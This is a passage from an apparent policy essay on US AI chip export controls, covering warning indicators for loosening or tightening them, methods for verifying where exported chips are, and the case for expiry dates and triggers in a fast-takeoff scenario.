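|---|---|---|
| China makes much more high-bandwidth memory | Intelligence agencies and industry analysts such as SemiAnalysis | Looser limits on chip sales, because China can replace more of what it cannot buy |
| A Chinese EUV machine enters commercial use | Firms that take chips apart, such as TechInsights | Looser equipment controls as China makes more machines |
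| Chinese models fall further behind | CAISI, Britain's AISI and Epoch AI | Keeping the controls, if the chip shortage is the cause |
| AI research speeds up sharply | METR or CAISI, with access to company data | Tighter chip controls, because AGI may be closer |

Memory output is the best early warning, because it changes some months before chip production does. If CXMT reached the output that SemiAnalysis forecasts for the end of 2028 by the end of 2027, officials should expect the chip controls to weaken sooner. They could reasonably begin a full review when the total computing power of the chips China produces reaches a fifth of that of Nvidia's, since the controls would then remove only about half of China's potential compute.

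The test for EUV should be whether ordinary customers can buy Chinese chips printed with EUV light. A prototype shouldn't count. China has no foreign EUV machines in production use, so such chips would probably be made on a Chinese machine.

The lag between models is the hardest to interpret, because critics and supporters of the controls can both cite it as evidence. A shorter lag should therefore trigger an investigation rather than an automatic rule change.

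Research speed would be the most useful signal for people worried about a fast takeoff, but it is hard to measure. If the law tightened controls once the pace of research doubled, METR's estimate for Anthropic could not show whether that had happened, because its confidence interval runs from well below double to well above it. Congress would also have to give evaluators access to company data.

### Checking where chips are and who uses them

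Governments often ban a whole category of sales because they can't tell honest buyers from smugglers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten ways to tell them apart that could be ready in about a year. It proposes them for enforcement and for monitoring future agreements on AI, but better checks would also make it safer to relax some controls.

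The most promising method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so for a round trip of t milliseconds the chip is at most

distance = 200 × t / 2 kilometers

away. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is no more than 400 kilometers away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, because an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A cryptographic key inside the chip proves that the right chip answered.

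Researchers have built a rough version of this for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method doesn't work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and a smuggler could defeat it by taking over one of the servers or using unusually fast connections.

Another method is to ask owners to send randomly chosen chips to an American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. If a company has secretly moved 10 percent of its chips to China and inspectors ask for 30 at random, the chance that at least one is missing is

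1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%.

This shouldn't disrupt a data center much, because data centers already replace faulty chips. In one study of 1,056 chips, about 0.45 percent needed replacing each year.

Visits by inspectors also work well, but they are expensive and smugglers can prepare for them. Prosecutors allege that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro sent servers to China, then filled a facility with fake ones with real-looking serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the machines run.

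BIS doesn't have enough staff to do all this itself. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, and they doubt that even the $450 million budget requested for 2027 would end the shortage.

Congress is considering part of this plan. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved unanimously in March 2026, would require exported AI chips to support location checks. The bill refers to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment", so better methods invented after it becomes law would not count. Tying the standard to the date of export would let it change as methods improve.

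Location checks would make it easier to relax controls on Malaysia than on China. BIS could waive its new license requirement for chips in Malaysia whose location is regularly verified. But for a chip in Shenzhen, the government needs to know what it is used for, and the methods for checking that are much weaker. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of comparing a customer's stated use with its known business as low, and of auditing how much computing power cloud companies supply as medium. These methods are not yet good enough for the government to be confident that weapons laboratories won't use chips sold to Chinese hospitals.

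### Objections to expiry dates and triggers

If China knows that a control will end in 2030, it can wait until then, but waiting helps the United States in some ways. A Chinese company that expects to buy from Nvidia again in two years has less reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's chips. And if AGI arrives before the control ends, China will have waited too long.

Announcing a future tightening is much riskier than announcing a relaxation, because it encourages buyers to stockpile, as Huawei did with foreign memory and Chinese fabs did with chipmaking machines. This is a reason to announce relaxations early and make restrictions take effect at once.

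Expiry dates also attract lobbying. As each deadline approached, Nvidia would have a strong reason to lobby against renewal, and Anthropic would probably lobby for it. But permanent rules attract lobbying too. Jensen Huang persuaded Trump to drop the H20 ban, which had no expiry date. Publishing each review, and stating in advance what evidence and test it would use, would at least make it easier to see whether officials had followed the evidence.

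Frequent changes can deter investment too. A company that spends billions on a data center in Malaysia needs to know whether it will still be able to get chips in three years. The existing rules already make such planning hard, since the November rule took effect three days after BIS released it. A review every two years would be easier to plan around than sudden annual revisions, as long as it replaced them.

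The most serious problem with triggers is that they may work too slowly in a fast takeoff. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic. If the government then gave companies 90 days to comply, as it did for existing data centers in November, the process would take about 24 weeks. At five times the old pace of research, AI would advance in that time by

24 × 5 = 120 weeks

of old-pace progress, or more than two years. BIS could save time by making a rule effective immediately, but a ban on chip sales would still do nothing about the chips already in China.

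A trigger could instead be based on expected progress, as Anthropic's safety threshold is. This would give earlier warning, but companies that stood to lose sales would dispute the forecast. A government that takes a fast takeoff seriously should therefore start with strict chip controls and use triggers to relax them.
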